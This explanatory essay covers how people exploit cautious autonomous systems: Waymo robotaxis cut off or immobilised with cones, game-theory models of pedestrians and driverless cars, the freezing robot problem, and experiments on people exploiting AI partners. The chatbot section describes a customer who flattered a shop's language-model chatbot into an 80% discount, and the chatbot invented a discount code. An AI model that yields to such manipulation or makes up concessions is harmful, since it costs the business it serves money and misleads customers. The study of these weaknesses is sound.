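# How people exploit the predictable caution of autonomous systems

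## What it means to exploit a cautious machine

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose actions without a person approving each one. Many give way when going ahead could hurt someone or upset a customer. A self-driving car stops for a person in its path, and a customer-service program may offer a refund to someone who complains. People learn what makes such a system give way, and some deliberately create those conditions.

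Three cases show how varied this exploitation can be. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, says she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous activist group, put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, which left each car stuck until someone removed the cone. In early 2026, the owner of a small British shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked the shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells the story for its legal interest.

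In these cases, people got a system to respond in a way that suited them by giving it an input, without breaking into a computer or changing any code.

### Policy, caution, reaction, exploitation

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to choose its action in each situation. *Predictable caution* is a policy of reliably taking the safe or generous action when a known cue appears, such as a person in the road or an angry complaint.

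An *adaptive reaction* is a change in people's behaviour that comes from what they have learned about the system's policy. It doesn't have to be selfish. A driver who leaves extra room behind robotaxis because robotaxis brake early has adapted to them, and so has a driver who cuts in front.

*Exploitation* is a narrower term that means deliberately producing the cue to gain from the system's caution. A pedestrian who crosses normally and has a robotaxi stop for her benefits from that caution without exploiting it. Exploitation is hard to count because it depends on what the person intended. Footage of a person in the road and a stopped car may look much the same whether the person was testing the car or hurrying to work.

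### How a driverless car comes to stop

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, equips each car with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

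Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with two parts. One combines the sensor readings into a picture of the objects around the car. The other predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths the car could follow. Separate software, the validation layer, then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" against any path that risks a collision.

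On this account, the car does not need a specific instruction to stop for a person standing in front of it. When someone is a metre from the bumper, almost any path forward risks a collision, so the car stays still. This is an inference, since Waymo's description gives no distances or thresholds, but it fits what people see on the street. Griffith writes in the New York Times report *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that self-driving cars stop moving if a person is nearby and that people can take advantage of this. Waymo's help page for riders whose trip has stalled describes the driving system as "cautious and defensive".

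Much of the policy is learned. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and is rewarded or penalized for what it does. The company can therefore change how cautious its cars are by retraining the model, so a habit people picked up from last year's cars may not work on this year's.

When the car cannot resolve a situation alone, it can call on *remote assistance*, staff who advise it from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, and an agent looks at the camera feeds and answers. In harder cases the agent can propose a path. The car's software compares the advice with its own readings and stays in control throughout. It may still stop the car if it rates that as the safest option, and roadside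 staff may then have to retrieve the car manually.

These agents do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Other companies let their remote staff drive the cars. Tesla's operators can do so at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told U.S. Senator Edward J. Markey, who questioned seven companies for his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also employ people who can drive their vehicles remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

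All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how much staff time a deliberate obstruction takes or what share of calls for help come from obstructions. Remote assistance also works poorly against someone who deliberately blocks a car. Griffith reports that when a man attacked an occupied Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, the support line told the passengers that the company would not manually direct the car away while someone stood nearby.

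### How a chatbot comes to give money away

Newer customer-service chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to write plausible replies. By itself, the model produces only words. It can write "here is your 25% code" followed by a string of letters that looks like a real code but may not exist in the shop's records.

A business lets a chatbot act by connecting it to tools. A developer writes a description of each tool, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. *Tool use with Claude*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the model selects a tool based on the customer's request and that description. In the most common arrangement, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model produces the tool's name and the details to fill in, such as an order number and an amount, and the business's own software runs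 the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates tools that fetch information from tools that take actions, such as updating a customer's record, and lists a refund agent among the specialised programs that a main agent can call on.

A *concession* is a discount, refund, credit or promise that a customer-service system grants. Its worth depends on which tools the business has connected to its chatbot. A chatbot without tools can only make promises, which a court might or might not enforce. A chatbot with a refund tool can move money before any employee has read the conversation, unless the business adds a check. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice, describes one such check. Developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether its effects can be reversed, how much access it has and how much money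 is at stake. The software then pauses before a high-risk step such as a large refund.

### Five conditions that make exploitation pay

Exploiting a cautious system is worth someone's while when five things hold together:

1. The system yields when a particular cue appears.
2. People can produce the cue cheaply.
3. The response is the same each time, so people can learn it.
4. Yielding costs the operator something and benefits the person who produced the cue.
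5. Little punishment or guilt follows.

The stop-sign driver meets most of these. Her cue is a car entering the junction out of turn, which she produces by pressing the accelerator. She saves a few seconds and delays the robotaxi and any passenger by about as long. Star-Telegram's *In Texas, who goes first at a four-way stop?* explains that the first vehicle to arrive goes first. She breaks that rule when she jumps the queue, but an officer would have to see her do it to enforce it. Robotaxis could in principle film such drivers and feed a system of automatic fines, but Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that this will never happen, at least in the West. Guilt does not seem to deter Rojas much either, since she put the video online herself.

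It is less certain that the cars will keep responding the same way. In the Wall Street Journal report *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) wrote that Waymos once waited politely at stop signs but had since become much more assertive. Some Austin residents whom InsideEVs quotes from Reddit had the same impression. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) also describes more aggressive driving, though it adds that the cars remain very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians are nearby. A driver who relies on the old policy is taking a larger risk than she may think. The case is also weak evidence because it is one person's description of her own habit.

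The cue here is a cone, which is cheap and takes seconds to place. The cars responded consistently enough for Safe Street Rebel to repeat the trick dozens of times within a few months. Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose cars the group also targeted, told KQED why a cone had this effect. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, offered a partial explanation from his work on open-source driving software, though he did not study either company's cars. He said developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and ordinary objects can then cause a car to stop when it could safely continue.

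The operator loses the use of a car and must get someone to free it. The activists gain attention for their campaign, so "benefit" in the fourth condition has to cover more than time and money. They were least sure about the punishment condition. They wore masks and spoke to reporters only anonymously because they did not know whether coning was legal.

The discount case fits worst. The customer had to work for the cue. According to the owner's account in the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, he spent an hour on the chat, got the program to demonstrate its arithmetic, steered it to percentages off an imaginary order and then acted impressed. An hour is still worth spending if it takes 80% off an order of more than £8,000, but the chatbot had run for over six months without trouble, and a single success does not show that the same talk would work twice. The checkout also rejected the discount code,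 which the chatbot had invented, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer, who had threatened to sue, got no discount.

### Malfunction, break-ins and honest mistakes

A stationary robotaxi has often simply failed. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a rider's video in which the car stopped sideways across a road in Atlanta, apparently because of chains hanging from a height barrier. A remote agent complained that the car was "not taking my suggestion". The site could not verify the story. If it is accurate, the car's caution delayed the rider and blocked part of the road, but nobody had hung the chains to trap it. The same stop would count as exploitation if someone had hung them for that purpose.

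Autonomous systems can also malfunction by being too incautious. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them.

A security break-in changes what the system does, for instance when an intruder steals a password or alters the software. Someone who exploits a system's caution leaves the system as it is and relies on it to follow its usual policy. The distinction is fairly clear for cars, although covering a car's sensors, which Griffith reports that a San Francisco man tried in 2024, is a borderline case. It is less clear for chatbots, because a person can do either by ordinary typing. Developers use the word "jailbreak" for text that gets a language model to disregard its instructions, and the checks in *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns* include a filter for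 it. Flattering a chatbot about its maths is very different from a jailbreak, but the two lie on a continuum.

Some people gain from a chatbot's error without having sought it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days after his flight. He applied in time, with a death certificate, and the airline refused. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him damages, as Hinojosa recounts. He had relied in good faith on a wrong answer from an official source. A similar dispute arose at BMW Toronto, where a chatbot offered a man about $7,000 more for his used car than the dealership was willing to pay, according to Yakin's *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*.

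Some sellers want their customers to haggle. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes Nibble, a chatbot that online shops use to bargain over prices. A shopper who negotiates a lower price with Nibble is using it as the seller intended.

### Protest and the law

Calling an act exploitation in this sense does not imply that it was wrong. Safe Street Rebel stopped cars to protest against the use of San Francisco as a testing ground. This meets the definition, whether or not the protest was justified, because the group deliberately used the cars' caution for its own ends.

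Much of a self-driving car's caution is what the law requires of any driver. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* advises drivers to give up their right-of-way when doing so will help prevent a collision. Under section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers must yield to pedestrians in crosswalks, marked or unmarked. A robotaxi that didn't yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk, in order to discourage people from stepping out, would break the law.

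The same section forbids pedestrians to stop or delay traffic unnecessarily in a crosswalk, so someone who blocks a robotaxi there for fun also violates it. But a police officer may not stop a pedestrian for such a violation unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. On a plain reading, this weakens the deterrent most for the most dependable cars, because the more reliably a car stops, the harder it is to say that anyone was in immediate danger.

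## The game of chicken against a driver who always yields

If the police rarely step in, a pedestrian stays on the kerb mostly because the car might not stop. The standard model for this in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is the *game of chicken*. Each side does best by going ahead while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

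Suppose two road users arrive at the same spot, and each can yield or go. The points in the table are invented, and more points are better. The first number in each pair is the score for the road user who picks the row, and the second is the score for the one who picks the column.

| | The other yields | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Go | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the other side yields with probability *p*, going ahead earns 100 points when it yields and nothing when it doesn't, an average of 100*p*. Yielding earns 70 points if the other side also yields and 20 if it doesn't, an average of 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 50*p*. Going ahead is the better choice when 100*p* is larger than 20 + 50*p*, which happens when the other side yields more than 40% of the time.

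Against a driver who always yields, *p* is 1. Going earns 100 points and yielding only 70, so a self-interested opponent goes every time. The driver then gets 20 points instead of the 70 each would get if both yielded. He can't do better by going at the last moment, because if both go he gets nothing. Yielding is therefore sensible at that point, but he loses out because his opponent could count on it beforehand.

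A pedestrian and a human driver can settle into either of two stable customs, one where the pedestrian waits and one where the driver does. In both, neither gains by changing their choice alone. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that where pedestrians normally wait, stepping out is more dangerous, which gives them another reason to wait. A car that stops for anyone who steps out can't sustain the custom where pedestrians wait, because any pedestrian who tries stepping out finds that it works.

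### How sure a pedestrian has to be

In the table, a crash is only 20 points worse than yielding to someone who goes, an unrealistically small difference for a person on foot. If a crash is scored at minus one million points, going ahead is the better choice only when the other side yields more than 99.997% of the time.

It is easier to work in seconds. Say that a pedestrian saves *T* seconds by stepping out if the car yields, and suffers a loss worth *C* seconds if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that the car doesn't yield. On average she gains (1 − *q*)*T* and loses *qC*, so stepping out pays when

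*q* < *T*/(*T* + *C*).

With *T* at 10 seconds and *C* at 1,000,000 seconds, the threshold is 10/1,000,010, or about 1 in 100,000. *C* is only about eleven and a half days because it is an average over everything that can happen after a car fails to yield, and often the pedestrian jumps back unhurt. If one such failure in a thousand killed her, and she valued the rest of her life at a billion seconds (about 32 years), the deaths alone would bring the average to a million seconds.

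Suppose a human driver fails to stop once in 10,000 encounters, and a machine once in 10 million. Stepping out in front of either saves a pedestrian almost 10 seconds. With the human, the risk of being hit is equivalent to losing 100 seconds on average, so she should wait. With the machine, it is equivalent to losing only a tenth of a second, so she comes out about 9.9 seconds ahead by stepping out.

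These figures depend heavily on *C*. On a fast road, where most failures to yield would kill her, *C* could be close to a billion seconds and the threshold close to 1 in 100 million, so she should wait for the machine too. *T* also varies between people. Someone late for a train has more to gain from the same ten seconds, and a protester or a bored teenager gains something other than time. The share of people who step out is therefore likely to rise gradually as cars become more reliable.

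### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of chicken to crosswalks and self-driving cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, which appeared online in October 2016 and in print in March 2018.

The model has two players, a pedestrian who wants to cross and the driver of a car approaching the crosswalk. The pedestrian gains by crossing at once instead of waiting for a gap or taking a detour, but risks injury or death if the car doesn't stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball describing her instant calculation as "what are the odds of survival?" The driver chooses whether to yield. He normally doesn't want to hit anyone, but he may be distracted, drunk or a sociopath.

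Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, Millard-Ball explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners. They have far more to lose in a collision, and for most people the chance of meeting an inattentive or intoxicated driver is too high to risk crossing. If the car drives itself, he argues, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, because it watches for people continuously, never drinks and obeys the law. He writes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who prefers death to losing, which a self-driving car can't do.

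Companies that accept liability for collisions also have a commercial reason to build cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists. According to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, Volvo and Google said that they would accept liability for any collision involving their self-driving vehicles.

To illustrate the consequences, Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which most cars drive themselves. Pedestrians cross wherever they like in Manhattan and San Francisco, and children play basketball on residential streets. Cyclists could ride in the traffic lane on streets without cycle lanes, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. Car trips would take longer, and he writes that for passengers they would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He expects some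 trips in dense centres to shift to walking and cycling.

He also expects self-driving cars to take advantage of each other. A car that can rely on other cars to brake can cut in front of them, which would worsen congestion. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his suggestion that manufacturers might exempt their own brand, programming a Honda to cut off a Toyota but not another Honda.

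Pedestrian-friendly streets are one of three outcomes he considers. Cities might instead use fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter policing of jaywalkers to keep traffic moving. Or people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians still hesitate to step in front of human drivers, who therefore get through town faster.

Millard-Ball's forecast is milder than some of the headlines about it. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), he said that some people would let the cars through while others asserted their legal rights, and that self-driving cars would be slower in cities but still viable. He deduced this from a model and had not tried it out himself. He told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed them a bit too late.

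### What the forecast depends on

The pedestrian wins in this model because the car is certain to detect her and then yield, and nobody is likely to punish her. The threshold *T*/(*T* + *C*) roughly shows how far each condition can weaken before she goes back to waiting.

If the car fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, it is as dangerous as the hypothetical human driver, and stepping out is no longer worth the risk. Even a car with perfect detection needs room to stop. Millard-Ball therefore limits his claim to places where sight lines and speeds leave enough braking distance. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour, braking hard enough to slow by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 13 metres to stop, not counting any delay before it brakes. At 20 miles per hour it needs about 6 metres. The forecast therefore fits slow city streets much better than wide, fast roads.

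The pedestrian also has to know which cars drive themselves. The Drive says that Volvo planned not to mark the self-driving cars in its pilot programme, and suggests that people would then hesitate to cut one off. The arithmetic supports this. If pedestrians can't tell the two invented drivers apart, and just one car in ten has a human at the wheel, the overall chance that a car fails to yield is already about 1 in 100,000, and pedestrians no longer gain by stepping out. Waymo's robotaxis are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so a pedestrian can pick them out while they are still a small minority, though she still has to look out for a human driver in the next lane.

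A car can deter pedestrians from stepping out without hurting anyone if it doesn't always yield. Suppose it sometimes creeps forward and makes the pedestrian step back, which delays her by 20 seconds. By the same formula, with *C* at 20, stepping out leaves her worse off on average once the car does this in more than a third of encounters. A delay this short has to be frequent to deter her, whereas a very small chance of being run over is enough.

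If a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, saving ten seconds by crossing in front of a car is worth less than six cents, so a $100 fine cancels the gain if she is fined about once in 1,800 crossings. That would take little policing, but California's limits on when officers may stop pedestrians could keep the actual rate close to zero when the car reliably yields. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) also warns that more jaywalking would strain traffic enforcement, and recommends proven street design instead.

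Scientific American and The Drive both discuss changing liability so that a pedestrian who broke the rules would be responsible for a collision. This seems unlikely to deter pedestrians much directly, since they already risk losing far more than money if a car hits them, and cars almost never do. It could affect them more through manufacturers, because a company that no longer paid for such collisions would have less reason to make its cars so cautious, and pedestrians would have to take that into account.

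The model also assumes that people weigh time against danger in a consistent and self-interested way. Some evidence from encounters with human drivers contradicts this. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compares four game-theoretic models and reports that drivers and pedestrians do not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) surveys decades of research on crossing and finds many influences that a simple threshold leaves out. Drivers yield more readily to groups of three or more, people in groups accept shorter gaps between cars, and local custom can override the formal rules.

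All of this is consistent with Millard-Ball's main point that people will step out more when it is less dangerous, but it makes the size of the change hard to predict from theory. Courtesy may keep many pedestrians from stepping out even when it is safe, although economic-game experiments suggest that people show less consideration to machines than to other people.

### The freezing robot problem

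Robotics researchers had already encountered a similar standstill with a different cause. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot's planning software classifies every path through a sufficiently complicated crowd as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a passable route usually exists.

Other researchers had mostly blamed poor prediction. A robot that is unsure where each person will walk has to keep clear of a wide area around everyone, and these areas soon cover the floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better prediction of each person can't solve the problem in general. If a robot treats people's paths as fixed, it can use only the floor they leave free, even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. As more people enter the room, that space shrinks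 and the best remaining path gets worse without limit. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block the robot's way, although they would part for someone coming towards them.

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the robot expects others to make some room for it. Trautman tested this in 488 runs at a California Institute of Technology dining hall during peak hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. At densities close to one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely.

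The remedy depends on how readily people actually give way. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that simulated pedestrians give way too easily. One of their planners had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs when they tested it on recordings of real pedestrians.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the same name for a problem that arises when pedestrians learn that an autonomous vehicle always stops for them and start to push in front of it. If every pedestrian did this at every opportunity, the vehicle would make no progress in a busy area.

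Both problems leave the robot stationary, but they call for different solutions. In Trautman's dining hall, people were willing to make room, and the robot had to learn to predict that they would. Camara and Fox's pedestrians have stopped making room because they gain by refusing, so a robot that predicts they will cooperate is wrong. Trautman designed his robot to go around anyone who showed no sign of moving. This is right for someone who hasn't noticed the robot, but it also rewards someone who has noticed it and refuses to move.

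Camara and Fox conclude that vehicles may need a *credible threat*, a believable chance that they will not yield, to give the other side a reason to hold back. The threat could be a collision or something less serious. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018), Fox, Camara and colleagues had already developed Sequential Chicken, a step-by-step version of the game, to analyse negotiations over who yields.

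### A fleet plays as one driver

No pedestrian could learn from her own experience that a particular driver fails to yield in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. By a common statistical rule of thumb, she would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of that, which would take more than 80 years if she crossed in front of the same driver ten times a day.

People can learn how a fleet behaves within days, because thousands of cars share one policy and an encounter with any of them is evidence about all of them. If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles met 50 pedestrians a day (an invented figure), the fleet would have about 300,000 encounters in two days. No individual sees more than a few of these, but people hear about others through safety statistics, news reports and strangers' videos. They also copy what they see in the street. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite research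 in which one pedestrian breaking the law made others more likely to break it.

Most people will probably act on much weaker evidence than they would need for a statistically sound conclusion. Someone who has watched a few videos may assume that every robotaxi is certain to stop, even though the next one may belong to another company or run newer software.

Human drivers don't have this problem, because pedestrians can't tell a careful driver from a careless one. They judge an approaching car by what they know of drivers in general, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. The risk that a driver is reckless therefore protects careful drivers too. Even if a careful driver always yields, pedestrians learn almost nothing from it about the next car, and she will probably never meet the same pedestrian again. A recognisable robotaxi lacks this protection, because pedestrians know that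 it doesn't have a reckless driver.

For the operator, this turns separate encounters into what game theorists call a repeated game, in which today's choice affects how others behave tomorrow. Yielding may be the best response to the person in the road now and still encourage more people to step out next week. The invented fleet has 150,000 encounters a day. If its reputation for yielding raises the share of pedestrians who step out by one percentage point, and each delays the car by 10 seconds, the fleet loses a little over four hours of driving time a day. One human driver who yielded just as reliably would barely change that share.

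In many repeated games, a player with a lot at stake would sometimes refuse to yield and take the loss, to teach the others to wait. A robotaxi operator can't do this by hitting people. A deliberate collision would be wrong and illegal. It would also be evidence that every car with the same policy would do the same, and regulators could take the whole fleet off the road.

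## Why people take more from machines than from other people

The pedestrian in the game of chicken cares only about her own time and safety. Real people also hold back because taking advantage of someone feels wrong, and this restraint works even when there is no danger. Suppose a pedestrian dislikes making a driver stop for her, and avoiding that feeling is worth *G* seconds to her. As before, she saves *T* seconds if the car yields and loses *C* if it doesn't. If the feeling is the same either way, stepping out pays when the chance *q* that the car doesn't yield satisfies

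*q* < (*T* − *G*)/(*T* + *C*).

Once her reluctance to take advantage of a car (*G*) is worth at least as much to her as the time she would save (*T*), she won't do it, however reliable the car is. For example, a reluctance worth ten seconds cancels a saving of ten seconds. If she feels no such reluctance towards a machine, only the danger deters her, and a good self-driving car removes most of that danger.

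Economists and psychologists have looked for this difference in games played for small sums of money. The *machine penalty* is the drop in people's cooperation when they know their partner is a machine. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) lists it as a recurrent finding.

### Mistrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. The difference matters to designers because making a machine cooperate more reliably would reduce mistrust but give people more to exploit.

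In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments to separate these explanations. They recruited 1,975 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one game, once, knowing whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI. Participants earned 50 cents plus up to $2, depending on how the game ended. In all but the last experiment, the researchers asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

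The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game, so unlike a self-driving car, it was no more likely to yield than a person. Any difference in how participants treated the AI and people had to come from what they believed or felt about their partner.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player can then split the gains, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other games, both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish choice earns a player more whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both are selfish. The game of chicken uses the points from the table in the previous section, and "cooperating" means yielding.

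| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person in every game, with no statistically significant differences. Mistrust therefore can't explain why they cooperated less with the AI. In Chicken, mistrust would have made them cooperate more, because a player who expects the other side to go ahead does best by yielding.

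The gap is widest for the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the partner has cooperated. Taking everything earns that player an extra 30 points, or 60 cents. On these figures, roughly four in ten participants would give up 60 cents to avoid exploiting a person but not to avoid exploiting a machine. This estimate is rough because different people faced the two kinds of partner.

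The evidence from the other two games is weaker. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. But Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a drop in cooperation. With two-sided tests, the overall gaps in these two games would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance, while the Trust result would easily pass any common test.

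### Why Stag Hunt rules out mere rivalry

People might enjoy beating a computer. In the Trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, exploiting a cooperative partner earns a player more money and puts the player ahead of the partner, so researchers can't tell from these games whether greed or rivalry motivates the player.

In Stag Hunt, a player's choice can show whether they want money or mainly want to win. Both players earn 100 points if both cooperate. A player who doesn't cooperate earns 50 whatever the partner does, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Against a cooperative partner, a player who wants money should cooperate and take 100, while one who mainly wants to win should refuse, giving up a dollar to finish ahead, 50 to 0.

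Few people accepted a worse result for themselves in order to beat the AI. The cooperation rate was 86% with a person and 80% with an AI, a difference that was not significant. Among players who expected cooperation, the rates were 98% and 91%, a small drop that was significant in a one-sided test. Karpus and colleagues attribute this drop to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

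Rivalry is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although it may contribute. Stag Hunt shows that few people would give up a dollar to beat a machine, but some might enjoy beating one when it also pays.

### The replications and the Reciprocity game

In four further experiments in 2020, Karpus and colleagues changed how they described the AI. They told half of the 636 participants that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, and told the others nothing about how it reasoned. Participants still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more of them yielded than in the earlier experiments. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Chicken result is the least stable, but it matters most for roads because Chicken is the closest of these games to an encounter at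 a crosswalk.

The ninth experiment tested how people respond to an unmistakable kindness. In the Trust game, a first player who cooperates may just hope to earn 70 points instead of 30, so Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity. The first player chooses whether to continue, then the second player does, and then the first player makes the final decision. The second player can't earn more by continuing than by stopping, so continuing is a risky favour. The first player can then return the favour, in which case each player earns a dollar, or take $2 and leave the second player with nothing.

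Most people in the first player's role chose to continue on their first move, 86% with a person and 91% with an AI. When people received a favour, 43% returned it if the other player was a person and 22% if it was an AI. Only about 50 people in each group reached that last decision, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. People who took the money reported much less guilt if they took it from an AI.

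### Guilt, and the comparison with Japan

If guilt restrains people, the machine penalty should be smaller where people feel as bad about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. In 2021, the researchers recruited 600 people in Japan through a similar online marketplace, translated the original instructions for the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and paid comparable amounts. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played these games in 2019.

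In the Trust game, Japanese second players cooperated with a person 66% of the time and with an AI 56% of the time, a difference that was not significant. American second players cooperated with a person 75% of the time and with an AI 34% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with a person 41% of the time and with an AI 42% of the time.

The study gives better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than that there is no penalty there. Across both games, among players in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The difference between the countries is clearer, although the evidence for it comes mostly from the Trust game, and it was not significant in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

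After each game, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt similarly guilty after exploiting a person. After exploiting an AI, they were also less happy than Americans, and angrier and more disappointed at the outcome.

This fits the guilt explanation but doesn't establish it. Karpus and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. They measured guilt only after the game and compared only people who had exploited their partner, so the averages leave out anyone whose guilt was strong enough to stop them. An experiment could test the explanation more directly by making some participants feel guiltier about exploiting the machine and seeing whether they cooperate more.

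Karpus and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the difference. Japanese participants may care more about their reputation even in front of a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who benefits from its success. The team also cites research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. In the 2021 paper, the team had proposed a reason that doesn't involve feelings. People may see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves one in return, and a machine's as simply what someone programmed it to do.

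### When a person gets the machine's money

Nobody benefited from the AI's points in the original experiments, so taking them may have seemed harmless. But a robotaxi may be carrying a passenger who is late for work, and a refund comes out of a shop's income.

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, tested how people played the Prisoner's Dilemma against an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. When they played the same partner for a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person. More of them also made the selfish choice while expecting the agent to cooperate.

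The result for single games conflicts with the American one, possibly because people hesitate to take money from a human beneficiary. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its winnings went to someone else. But the gap in repeated games shows that a human beneficiary doesn't fully protect the machine. Regular customers of a shop and people who walk the same street every day are also in a repeated game, so the repeated-game result may be more relevant to them.

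### Machines that talk, and machines that sometimes refuse

The AI in Karpus's games made a single choice without communicating, but newer studies use language models, which can negotiate first. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Some students played with other students, and others with agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

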